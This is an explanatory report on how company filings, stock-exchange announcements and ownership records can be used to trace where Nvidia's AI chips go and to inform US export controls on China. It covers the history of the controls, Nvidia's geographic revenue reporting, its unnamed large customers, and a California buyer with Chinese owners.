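# Using company disclosures to track where AI chips are used and to inform export controls

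## AI chip export controls and what companies must disclose

Export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge can leave the country. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to advanced AI chips, chiefly to limit the computing power China can use for military purposes or for its most capable AI models. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built to train or run AI models. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, sells them under names such as H100, H20 and H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that nobody may send controlled goods to without a licence.

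BIS can see who has applied to ship which chips to whom, but almost nobody else can. Journalists and researchers have no access to the licence files, and Nvidia does not publish its sales ledger, so they rely on the annual reports, stock-exchange announcements, ownership records and partner lists that companies in the trade publish. These documents are hard to use for tracking chips mainly because companies write them for investors and customers.

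### From designer to renter

Nvidia designs its chips, and other companies, mainly TSMC of Taiwan, manufacture them. A server maker such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell or Supermicro then mounts the finished accelerators in servers, often eight to a machine. A direct customer buys from Nvidia itself and is very often a server maker or a distributor. An indirect customer gets Nvidia's chips through a direct customer. A cloud operator puts the servers in its own data centre or in a leased hall, and sells time on them to renters, who may never see the machines.

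In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a server maker in Taiwan buys 1,000 accelerators from Nvidia, builds them into servers, and sells the servers through a distributor to a cloud operator in Singapore. The operator installs them in Malaysia and rents the whole cluster to a software company in Beijing, which uses it to train a commercial chatbot.

| Question | Answer in this case | Where an outsider might look |
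|---|---|---|
| Who is the buyer? | The Taiwanese server maker (direct customer); the Singaporean operator (indirect customer) | Nvidia's revenue by country; the operator's accounts |
| Where is the chip? | Malaysia | Customs records; data-centre announcements |
| Who is the end user? | The software company in Beijing | Customer statements; partner lists |
| What is the end use? | Training a commercial model | Purchase tenders; technical papers; often nothing at all |

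Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and China are therefore all correct answers to the question of where the chips went. Each answer can also change separately. If the Beijing company lets a military institute run simulations on the cluster, the end user and end use change, but the invoices and customs entries stay the same. Trucking the servers out of Malaysia and shipping them to Shenzhen would change their location without changing the sales records. Moving a chip from its declared buyer or location to one that the authorities have not approved, as in the second example, is usually called diversion.

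James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent each had a US-licensed allowance of what he understood to be up to 100,000 H200s, and that most of those chips had to stay outside mainland China. Counting them all as "sales to China" would correctly identify the buyers as Chinese but wrongly suggest that all the chips could go to mainland China.

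The paperwork can also be false. In August 2025 US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with illegally exporting AI chips through a Californian company, ALX Solutions, by way of freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, an article by lawyers at Morrison Foerster, lists the warning signs in the complaint. The company allegedly named freight forwarders, which pass goods on to others, as the final recipients, and received money from firms in mainland China and Hong Kong that were not listed as recipients. According to the complaint, the founders set up the company 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips. These are allegations, but they explain why analysts look at a company's age and at who paid.

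Renting chips remotely involves no smuggling and, for most of the period, needed no licence. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes how firms build and run advanced AI systems by leasing time on large clusters without importing a chip. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), traces the legal basis to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore serve a Chinese customer even when shipping that customer the same hardware would have required a licence. BIS narrowed the scope for such rentals in November 2026, and lawyers at Morrison Foerster think some of what it wrote then about the legal status of earlier rentals is open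 to challenge.

A Chinese company that rents AI chips located abroad creates no import record in China. Its accounts may record the rent as a service fee, together with its other payments to cloud providers. Chinese companies could therefore be using many AI chips even when few are counted entering China.

### The US controls in outline

- October 2022. BIS began to require licences for sending the most powerful accelerators to China, among them Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market in which it had cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts.
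- October 2023. With the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency amended the first rule. It now looked at a chip's total processing performance and at how densely the chip packs that performance, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. Nvidia then designed the weaker H20.
- April 2025. BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. In August 2025 the agency approved sales of the H20 and of a rival chip from AMD, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.
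- January and February 2026. On 13 January BIS moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and H200 licences followed from February. Under the text in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States, and an independent laboratory must examine every shipment. The chips also pass through the United States on their way, where the government collects a 25% tariff.
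- November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and sets the rules as they stand in December. A licence was already necessary for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever it took delivery. BIS now also requires one for chips bound for data centres that will rent significant computing power to such companies, and for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. (The rule's text has "super intelligence" where earlier ones had "artificial intelligence", after an executive order changed the official term.)

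In the same week, Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China even though it had US approval, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Knowing what the rules permit therefore doesn't establish what a company ships, which needs separate evidence.

In 2022 the controls mostly required an exporter to know how powerful a chip was and which country it was going to. By the end of 2026 the exporter must also know who owns the customer and who rents from the customer. Shipping forms cover the chip and its destination fairly well but barely cover ownership or rental. Company records sometimes include this information, so they have become more useful to outsiders.

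### Compulsory filings and who checks them

A company listed on a US exchange reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, on standard forms. US companies such as Nvidia use three of them. The 10-K is the annual report, which describes the business and its risks and includes a full set of audited accounts. The 10-Q covers each of the first three quarters of the year in less detail, and outside accountants review it without a full audit. The 8-K announces particular events, such as a major contract or the departure of a chief executive, usually within four business days.

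The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the annual and quarterly reports. SEC staff must review each listed company's filings at least once every three years, and they can write to the company with questions. These checks make the reported figures more reliable, but they don't cover where the chips are used. An auditor tests whether Nvidia booked a sale properly, but has no duty to find out which building the chip ended up in.

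Chip research relies mainly on two requirements in American accounting standards. A company must report revenue from its home country and from abroad, and it must list any single foreign country separately if the amount is material. The company may choose how to assign sales to countries but must state its method. It may use the place where it sends the invoice (the billing-location basis) or the country where its direct customer has its headquarters (the headquarters basis). In the invented case above, neither method would necessarily assign the sale to Malaysia, and neither would assign it to China.

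A company must also disclose when a single customer accounts for 10% or more of its revenue, and how much revenue came from that customer. It doesn't have to name the customer, so companies usually use labels such as "Customer A" and "Customer B".

Hong Kong and mainland China also require listed companies to disclose deals above a certain size. On the Hong Kong exchange, a company compares a transaction with its own assets, revenue, profits and market value. If the deal reaches 5% of any of these, the company generally has to publish an announcement describing the deal and the other party, and at 25% it generally needs a shareholder vote. The main boards in Shanghai and Shenzhen have similar rules, with general thresholds of 10% for an announcement and 50% for a vote. The exchanges are the first to enforce these rules, under the oversight of the Securities and Futures Commission in Hong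 Kong and the China Securities Regulatory Commission on the mainland.

The tests measure a purchase against the size of the company, so a small company has to announce purchases that a large one doesn't. A small data-centre company that spends the equivalent of a third of its assets on servers has to announce the purchase. Tencent could buy many times as many servers and only have to report a line for capital spending. Hong Kong also exempts trading in the ordinary course of business, so a reseller that buys servers as stock may not have to announce the purchase, while an operator that buys the same servers as equipment would. The announcements are good evidence of individual purchases, but they leave out too many to give a good estimate of the market's size.

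Press releases, partner lists, customer case studies and conference slides are voluntary statements with no required format, and auditors don't check them. A company can take a page down the day after somebody asks about it. Laws against misleading investors still apply to a listed company's publicity, but a private cloud firm runs little risk if it puts a famous company's logo on its website when the relationship amounts to one trial account. Any bias is usually towards exaggeration, because companies publish this material to impress. Even so, voluntary statements are often the only place where a company names an end user, because no compulsory filing requires it to.

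### Materiality

Much of what a US company must disclose depends on whether the information is material to investors. Under the standard definition, which the Supreme Court gave in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. Courts apply the same idea to decisions to buy or sell. For events that may or may not happen, the Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that materiality depends on both how probable the event is and how large it would be for the company.

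The threshold for significance is different for national security, and the November 2026 rule lets us quantify the difference. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), BIS treats the computing power that a data centre provides to Chinese-headquartered companies as significant once it exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 has a total processing performance of roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, they cost about $23 million.

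Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025 was $130.5 billion. A sale of $23 million is less than 0.02% of that, too little to matter to shareholders. At the same assumed price, a single customer could have bought 400,000 chips that year without reaching the 10% threshold. Nvidia can therefore follow every disclosure rule and publish nothing about a cluster that BIS would want to license.

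A government decision that threatens billions in sales is material to investors whatever its effect on security, which is why they learned of the H20 licence requirement from an 8-K that Nvidia filed in April 2025. Company filings are therefore most informative about large sums and sudden losses, and least informative about the small, inconspicuous shipments that smugglers prefer.

### Why the licence files stay closed

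Outsiders need company disclosures largely because they cannot read the export licences. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section for the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to withhold licence applications, the licences, decisions on them and evidence from investigations. It also exempts this material from requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The Commerce Secretary may release the material after determining that release is in the national interest.

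The rule keeping export licence information confidential predates AI chips. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group, challenged the secrecy under an earlier statute and lost in the D.C. Circuit in *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003). The Commerce Department has defended the secrecy largely on commercial grounds. It argues that exporters share their plans under a promise of confidentiality, and that a rival who learned the names of licence holders could infer a good deal about their business. That concern is fair, but the rule gives exporters of AI chips to China the same protection as any other exporter. The declarations that exporters file for each shipment are also confidential, under a separate law.

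The government must keep export licence information confidential, but a company may disclose its own licence, and securities law may require it to if the licence is worth enough money. As a result, information that the government cannot release sometimes appears in a company's quarterly report (Form 10-Q).

The chairman or senior minority member of a congressional committee with jurisdiction can demand licence information from BIS, which must supply it. The committee may not publish information that companies submitted in confidence unless the full committee determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licence data on Nvidia's and AMD's chips for China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) attributes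 the release to the chairman's own authority and does not mention a decision by the full committee.

According to the committee, sellers asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) noted that all four Chinese companies the committee singled out are on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed companies. The committee called the disclosure the most detailed public one in the history of the act.

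However, the release does not show how many chips sellers delivered, to which data centres or for whose use, so outsiders still have to work this out from other records. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips* (2026) reports that the entries, for approvals from December 2025 to May 2026, are marked "Approved, not shipped". The figure of 879,000 is the most that sellers could lawfully ship under those licences. In July the commerce official Jeffrey Kessler had told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

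## What chip sellers' financial filings show about destinations

Nvidia's annual and quarterly reports each include a table that divides revenue by the customer's country, listing the United States, Taiwan, China and everywhere else. The chips may go to a different country from the customer's, although journalists and legislators often cite the table as evidence of where AI chips go.

Nvidia builds the table by assigning one country to each sale it makes to a direct customer, then adding up the sales for each country. The totals combine all of its products, including H20 accelerators, network switches, graphics cards for gaming PCs and computers for self-driving cars. Until the middle of 2025, Nvidia used the billing-location basis. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, it switched to the headquarters basis and recalculated earlier years to match. In *Segment Information*, the note to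 the accounts that contains the annual table, Nvidia explains that it believes the new basis better represents the geography of its revenue, and warns that the end customer and the shipping location may differ from the headquarters.

Suppose a Chinese internet company uses its Singapore office to order Nvidia network switches for a data centre in Malaysia. The old basis counts the sale under Singapore, and the new basis, which uses the customer's headquarters, counts it under China. Neither counts it under Malaysia, where the switches are. If the company instead buys the switches as part of a system from a Taiwanese manufacturer, the headquarters basis counts Nvidia's sale under Taiwan, because the manufacturer is Nvidia's direct customer.

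### One year counted twice

Because Nvidia recalculated its past figures, anyone can compare the two methods on the same sales. Fiscal 2025 is the best year for this. It ended on 26 January 2025, so most of it fell in 2024. Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2025) was its last annual report to break down sales by billing location. The data-visualisation site Voronoi (2025) reproduces those figures, and Nvidia published the recalculated ones a year later.

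| Fiscal 2025 revenue, $ billion | Billing-location basis | Headquarters basis | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 | +16.2 |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 | +3.0 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 | +7.9 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | no separate line | see next row |
| Other countries | 7.9 | 4.4 | −27.2, together with Singapore |

Nvidia's total revenue is $130.5 billion on both bases, but switching from one to the other raises the China line by 46%, from 13% of revenue to 19%, with no change in chip shipments.

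The $7.9 billion is a net figure. Sales to Chinese-headquartered companies that had their invoices sent abroad came into the China line. Sales that Nvidia had invoiced to an address in China, but to a company with its headquarters elsewhere, went out of it. A Taiwanese manufacturer's factory in Shenzhen would be an example. The published figures fix only the difference between the two amounts:

sales that came in − sales that went out = $7.9 billion

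The amount that moved out of the China line cannot be less than zero, so at least $7.9 billion moved in. This means that in fiscal 2025, Chinese-headquartered companies were invoiced for at least $7.9 billion of Nvidia products at addresses outside mainland China and Hong Kong. The actual amount could be much higher. For example, Nvidia's table would be the same if $12 billion had moved in and $4.1 billion had moved out. The maximum is $25.0 billion, the whole of the new China line, but that would require that no Chinese-headquartered customer was invoiced in China all year.

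Some of the $7.9 billion increase in the Chinese line very probably came from the Singapore line, which disappeared in the same recalculation. But the recalculation does not establish that the invoices for those sales went to addresses in Singapore. The US line rose by twice as much as the Chinese one, and Nvidia has not published how it divided the Singapore sales among the other countries. Chinese companies also have offices in the United States and in the countries that Nvidia grouped as "other", and invoices to those offices could account for most of the increase.

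The recalculation is even less informative about chips inside China. The sales it moved into the China figure might be H20s that Nvidia lawfully delivered to Beijing and billed to a purchasing office abroad, gaming cards, or equipment for a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia that never entered China. The higher figure is a better estimate of what Chinese companies buy directly from Nvidia, but it gives no reason to raise an estimate of how many accelerators are in the country, and it is not evidence of smuggling. Sales to a smuggler's front company headquartered in Malaysia would be counted under "other".

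A comparison over several periods is more suggestive, because the gap between Nvidia's China revenue by billing location and by customer headquarters widened. Nvidia's original annual report for fiscal 2024 put China revenue at $10.3 billion by billing location. The recalculated figure by headquarters is $12.3 billion, a difference of $2.0 billion, or 16% of revenue from Chinese-headquartered customers. The difference rose to $7.9 billion (32%) in fiscal 2025. For the three months to April 2025, it was more than $4 billion (43%), since Voronoi's *Nvidia Quarterly Revenue by Geographic Region (Q1 2015–Q1 2025)* (2025) gives $5.5 billion by billing location and Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) gives $9.7 billion by headquarters.

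Those percentages are minimums, so the true shares could have moved less evenly. Still, Chinese companies were most likely making a growing share of their purchases through offices abroad. They may have been equipping data centres outside China or just centralising their purchasing. The filings don't show which, and the difference matters a great deal for export controls.

### What the Singapore figure meant

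Before Nvidia changed its method, its revenue figure for Singapore attracted more suspicion than any other. Singapore has few large data centres but appeared to account for 18% of Nvidia's revenue, and some American legislators and commentators suspected that the chips were going on to China. According to Voronoi, Nvidia replied that customers mainly use Singapore to centralise invoicing, and that shipments there came to less than 2% of total revenue.

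The explanation is plausible, since multinational companies often have one regional office handle purchasing for all of Asia. It also rules out the simplest version of the suspicion. Nvidia billed $23.7 billion to Singapore in fiscal 2025, but it can have shipped no more than about $2.6 billion (2% of its revenue) of those goods there. At least $21 billion went directly to other places, which Nvidia did not list.

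One reason for caution about Nvidia's "less than 2%" figure is that a small percentage can still represent many chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.6 billion would buy about 87,000 accelerators, over a hundred times the quantity that BIS now treats as significant when a data centre rents computing power to Chinese companies. The true amount could be far smaller, because $2.6 billion is the upper limit.

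The other reason is that the 2% figure covers only Nvidia's own shipments, and Nvidia very often ships accelerators to server factories. If a manufacturer in Taiwan puts the chips in servers and sends them to Singapore, the figure doesn't count that second shipment. It therefore doesn't limit how many Nvidia chips could have been running in Singapore or passing through it. To find that out, a researcher needs the server makers' shipment data or customs records.

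Reporting revenue by customers' headquarters removed the separate line for Singapore. Outsiders can now see more of what Chinese companies spend, but they have lost the only regular figure for purchases made through Singapore. All the countries in the "other" category together accounted for just $4.3 billion in fiscal 2026.

### Chinese revenue without Hopper chips

Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2026) reports $19.7 billion in revenue from customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong for fiscal 2026, which ended on 25 January 2026. Some press accounts describe this sum as Nvidia's sales to China. One way to test that description is to work out how much of the revenue could have come from AI chips that went to China.

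The H20 was the main accelerator that Nvidia could sell in China that year. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter to April 2025, when the US government told the company it needed a licence, and no H20 sales to customers in China in the following quarter. H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to October, according to *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*. The chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that sizeable orders had never arrived and blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Licences for the more powerful H200 came only in February 2026, after the year had ended. The H20 sales to China that Nvidia quantified therefore total about $4.65 billion, less than a quarter of the $19.7 billion.

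The next quarter, the three months to 26 April 2026, is a clearer test because Nvidia reported shipping no Hopper-generation data-centre products (which include the H100, H200 and H20) to China and earning nothing from its H200 licences. It still received $4.55 billion from customers headquartered in China, nearly half of the $9.66 billion it had received from them a year earlier. Of that earlier revenue, $4.6 billion corresponded to Hopper shipments to China. Excluding those shipments, revenue from these customers was about $5.1 billion in the earlier quarter, compared with $4.55 billion in the later one.

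Several things could account for it:

- Gaming cards, workstation cards and car computers. Chinese companies assemble graphics cards and PCs for buyers around the world, and Chinese car makers use Nvidia's driving computers. Nvidia now reports these products, with some others such as robotics, as "Edge Computing".
- Networking equipment. Nvidia sells the switches, adapters and cables that connect servers in a data centre. They brought in $31.4 billion worldwide in fiscal 2026, and a Chinese company can use them with processors from other makers.
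- Data-centre chips outside the Hopper generation. Nvidia's statement about shipments to China in the April 2026 quarter covers Hopper only. It leaves room for weaker cards that fall below the control thresholds.
- Goods delivered outside China. Lenovo, a large maker of PCs and servers, has a headquarters in Hong Kong and factories on several continents. If Nvidia counts it as Chinese, a server that Lenovo builds in Europe for a European bank adds to the China line. A Chinese company's own data centre abroad would do the same. If the chips were above the control thresholds, BIS would generally have a licence application on file.

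Nvidia has not published a breakdown, but its other figures make the first explanation somewhat less likely. Edge Computing products brought in $6.4 billion worldwide in the April 2026 quarter, and Chinese-headquartered companies would have had to make 71% of those purchases for these products alone to account for the China revenue. The required share for all of fiscal 2026 is similar, at 68%, since Chinese revenue excluding H20 sales was about $15 billion and gaming, workstation, automotive and miscellaneous products brought in $22.2 billion worldwide.

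A share that high seems unlikely because Taiwanese card makers and American PC makers are large customers for the same products, although it is possible given how much of the world's electronics Chinese companies assemble. The China figure therefore probably includes some data-centre equipment, and networking is an obvious candidate. The figures don't show whether any of the rest consists of AI accelerators.

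This kind of check has become harder. In the April 2026 quarter, Nvidia also changed how it divides revenue by market. It used to list networking, gaming, workstation and automotive products separately. It now reports one Edge Computing figure and splits data-centre revenue between very large cloud and internet companies ("Hyperscale") and all other customers. The second group, which includes smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises, brought in $37.4 billion that quarter. The smaller clouds matter to export-control researchers, but Nvidia does not report revenue from them by country.

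Nvidia's later 2026 results add mainly forecasts that exclude data-centre computing revenue from China. In August, Nvidia (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion and said its outlook for the next quarter assumed no such revenue. In November, it reported $115.8 billion, of which it attributed $107.6 billion to data centres. Its outlook again excluded data-centre computing revenue from China, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's 8-K.

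This assumption covers only the coming quarter and only processors, not switches or gaming cards. It does not mean that Nvidia sells nothing to China, though commentators can easily read it that way. A cautious company may also leave uncertain sales out of a forecast and then make them. Such sales might attract little notice, since $1 billion of H200s would have been less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026.

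The China line also leaves out much of what Chinese companies use, including servers they buy from Taiwanese or American manufacturers, clusters they rent from foreign cloud operators, and chips that reach them through front companies elsewhere. It is therefore not an upper or lower bound on the number of AI chips in China, or on the number that Chinese companies control.

### Taiwan and the United States

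Nvidia received $42.3 billion in revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan in fiscal 2026, more than twice as much as from those headquartered in China. Taiwan's data centres are far too small to account for that much spending, but its companies build servers for the rest of the world. In a note to the table, Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese-headquartered customers was attributable to end customers based in the United States and Europe.

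The note is useful because it covers more than the direct customer, unlike the table, but it gives no region for 24% of the revenue. Nvidia does not say how much of the $42.3 billion came from data-centre products. If all of it did, that 24% would be about $10.2 billion, which is the most that could have gone through Taiwanese companies to data-centre customers based outside the United States and Europe. Those customers might be in Japan, the Gulf states, Taiwan itself, South-East Asia or China. At $30,000 a chip, that would buy about 340,000 accelerators.

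An end customer "based in" one country may also keep its chips in another. If an American cloud company installs Taiwanese-built servers in Malaysia and rents them to a company in Beijing, the end customer is still based in the United States, and the revenue still counts toward the 76%. The estimate makes large-scale sales to unknown buyers through Taiwan look less likely, but it doesn't show where the American and European companies put their machines or whom they serve.

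The US line is the largest, at $149.6 billion, or 69% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026, and it reached 78% in the quarter to April 2026. Nvidia provides no note on where those customers' chips ended up. American cloud companies run data centres around the world, and American server makers such as Dell and Supermicro export to many countries, so the US line is the least informative one for tracing chips abroad, even though it covers most of the revenue.

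Nvidia does not explain in the note whether it assigns customers to countries by the headquarters of the subsidiary that buys or by that of the parent. The choice could determine whether a company such as Aivres, a server maker in California with ownership ties to Inspur of China, counts as American or Chinese.

### The unnamed customers

Under the rule on customers that account for 10% or more of revenue, Nvidia reported that one direct customer accounted for 22% of its revenue in fiscal 2026 (about $47.5 billion) and another for 14% (about $30.2 billion). The year before, the three largest had accounted for 12%, 11% and 11%. Sales became more concentrated in the quarter to April 2026, when three direct customers accounted for 21%, 17% and 16%, together more than half of Nvidia's revenue.

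Combining these percentages with the geographic table narrows down where the largest customers are headquartered. The largest customer in fiscal 2026 spent $47.5 billion. All customers headquartered in Taiwan together spent $42.3 billion, those in China $19.7 billion and those in other countries outside the United States $4.3 billion. Only the US total is large enough to include the largest customer, so that customer must be headquartered in the United States. The customer at 14% could be headquartered in the United States or Taiwan.

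For the April 2026 quarter, the same method places all three large customers in the United States, because even the smallest spent about $13.1 billion, more than the whole Taiwan line of $12.0 billion. Rounding does not affect these results, since even 15.5% of the quarter's revenue is more than $12.6 billion. The method assumes that Nvidia assigns all of a customer's purchases to one country. If a manufacturing group buys through subsidiaries that Nvidia assigns to different countries, the method could wrongly place the group in the United States, because its combined purchases could exceed every other country's line. The method also does not work for fiscal 2025, because a customer at 12% of revenue, or $15.7 billion, would have fit within the American, Taiwanese or Chinese total.

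Knowing that a customer is American doesn't tell us what kind of company it is. In its report for fiscal 2025, Nvidia described the direct customers of its data-centre business as server makers, system integrators (which assemble complete installations) and distributors. In the following year's report, Nvidia also listed cloud providers and AI model makers as direct customers, and said that some of them arrange the final assembly themselves. The customer behind the $47.5 billion might therefore be a cloud company that buys chips for data centres it runs itself, or a server maker that supplies hundreds of buyers, in which case Nvidia's filing doesn't show who runs the machines.

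The 10% rule, which requires companies to report sales to any customer that provides at least 10% of revenue, is a poor way to find Chinese buyers. In fiscal 2026, 10% of Nvidia's revenue was $21.6 billion, more than all Chinese-headquartered customers spent together, so no Chinese company could have reached the threshold. In fiscal 2025, the threshold was $13.0 billion and China revenue was $25.0 billion, so Nvidia would have had to report a single dominant Chinese buyer. As Nvidia's sales elsewhere grow, larger Chinese purchases can go unreported under this rule.

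Indirect customers are even harder to measure. Nvidia has sometimes used purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data to estimate how much revenue came from a large indirect customer. It has warned that the actual amount may differ. In its annual report for fiscal 2024, it estimated that one indirect customer accounted for about 19% of revenue, while no direct customer accounted for more than 13%. The largest buyer that year therefore bought mainly through intermediaries. For fiscal 2026, Nvidia defines indirect customers and says that its revenue depends on a limited number of them, but the note gives percentages only for direct customers.

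These estimates, like the one for Taiwan, show that Nvidia has unpublished information about end customers, but not that it can trace every chip. For example, a company can know that most of a Taiwanese manufacturer's order is for one American cloud provider but have little idea where a distributor's last few hundred servers went.

### How far to trust the figures

Some claims in these filings are better supported than others. Revenue by customer headquarters comes from invoices and customer records, and auditors check it for the annual report. The 76% figure for Taiwan is an estimate. Nvidia's reason for changing its method is an opinion, which it introduces with "we believe".

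Nvidia explicitly warns about opinions of this kind in its annual report for fiscal 2025 and its quarterly report for April 2026. It says that "we believe" and similar statements reflect the information available to it on the filing date. That information may be "limited or incomplete", and readers should not assume that Nvidia has conducted an exhaustive inquiry.

Lawyers write such warnings to protect a company against investors' lawsuits. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong, though it may mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. So if Nvidia writes that it believes its products are not reaching a certain kind of user, that shows what the company is prepared to say after an unknown amount of checking, but is much weaker evidence of who uses the chips. A statement that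 it made no Hopper shipments to China in a given quarter deserves more weight, because Nvidia can check it against its own delivery records.

In November 2026, American newspapers reported that the SEC was investigating Nvidia's accounting. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* summarizes their reports. The inquiry is at an early stage and may end without charges, and *The Wall Street Journal* could not establish its precise focus. Nothing in these reports connects the inquiry to the geographic table, and it is a reason to watch for corrections but not yet to discard the figures.

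### Other sellers count differently

AMD, Nvidia's closest American rival in AI chips, still reports revenue by billing location. If a Chinese company orders through Singapore, Nvidia counts the revenue under China and AMD counts it under Singapore. Adding the two companies' China figures therefore gives a total with no clear meaning.

AMD told investors that its sales to China in the last quarter of 2025 included about $390 million from the MI308, an accelerator it had designed for the Chinese market. This figure links a named AI chip to a destination, as Nvidia's $4.6 billion for the H20 did. Such figures appear irregularly, but they are better evidence about AI chips in China than anything in the geographic tables.

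The server maker Supermicro reports sales by the country or region to which it ships. A shipping destination is closer to the chips' physical location than an invoice address or a headquarters, and Supermicro's figures cover shipments that Nvidia's table leaves out. If Supermicro buys accelerators from Nvidia and sends the finished servers to Singapore, Nvidia records an American sale and Supermicro an Asian one. Adding the two figures would count the same chips twice. Supermicro's regions are also broad, so a line for Asia may combine servers for Japan with servers for Singapore or Malaysia.

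Dell discloses less, splitting its revenue only between the United States and all other countries combined. Most of that revenue comes from PCs, storage and ordinary servers. If a Dell server with eight Nvidia accelerators goes to a data centre in Malaysia, Nvidia records the accelerators as US revenue and Dell records the server as foreign revenue, and neither company's geographic table lists Malaysia.

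## What buyers and their parent companies disclose

Sellers' accounts report chips as national totals, but a buyer's own documents sometimes link a named company to a particular batch of servers. The CBS News investigation *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026), published on 25 November, reports that at least two of Nvidia's Californian customers have Chinese owners. One is RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose.

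According to Faisal's (2026) summary in *CBS Investigation*, CBS identified RiCloud AI's parent as Yuxing InfoTech, a Shenzhen-based company listed in Hong Kong. CBS also found that RiCloud AI had agreed to lease 300 Nvidia B300 servers for $120 million to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky. The B300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is more powerful than the H200.

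The US government has not accused RiCloud AI or Aivres, the two companies CBS examined, of wrongdoing (AIAIAI.FYI, *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips to two Chinese-owned California*, 2026).

### From a San Jose address to a Hong Kong listing

California's business register gives a company's address, officers and directors, but not its shareholders. The United States has no public register of beneficial owners, the people or bodies that ultimately own or control a company. Analysts can therefore often trace ownership more easily by starting from a publicly listed parent. The parent's annual accounts list its main subsidiaries and the percentage it owns of each, and an analyst can search those lists for the buyer's name, address or directors.

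Yuxing InfoTech's *2025 Annual Report* lists a San Jose address among the group's places of business. Stock News' *Yuxing Infotech (08005) Calls Off Sale of US Land and Property* (2026) identifies RiCloud Corp. as an indirect, wholly owned subsidiary that had been trying to sell its US land and property for $110 million.

RiCloud Corp. and RiCloud AI Inc. are different companies. Their shared name and city make a connection very likely, but don't show that Yuxing owns all or even most of RiCloud AI. A company with a related name could also be a joint venture or a director's private company. CBS calls Yuxing the parent, and the percentage it owns would be shown in RiCloud AI's share records and in the list of subsidiaries in Yuxing's accounts. Going by Faisal's dates, RiCloud AI was incorporated around the start of October 2025, so Yuxing's 2025 accounts are the first that could list it.

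Identifying the parent's headquarters also takes some judgement. Yuxing has its registered office in Bermuda and lists places of business in Hong Kong, Shenzhen, Beijing, Zhongshan and San Jose, but doesn't identify any of them as its head office. An analyst who relied only on the registered office would classify it as a Bermudian company. Whether the headquarters is in Shenzhen or Hong Kong matters less, because BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China for these controls.

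The last step is to find out who owns the parent. Hong Kong requires anyone who holds 5% or more of a listed company's voting shares, directly or through companies they control, to disclose the holding. Faisal describes Yuxing's chief executive, Cong Yu, as a co-owner with a degree in National Defense Mobilization from a Chinese military college. Yuxing confirms the degree in its biography of him and specifies that the college belongs to the navy. His education is relevant to a check on the company's connections, but it is not evidence of who uses the company's chips.

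### What the whisky importer told its investors

Agencia has published more about the lease than you would expect from such a small company. Its shares trade on Nasdaq, so it reports to the SEC, using Form 20-F for its annual report and Form 6-K for news during the year. edgar.tools' *Agencia Comercial Spirits Ltd* gives its 2025 revenue as $6.21 million and its total assets as $28.22 million. The $120 million lease is more than four times those assets, so investors would consider it material.

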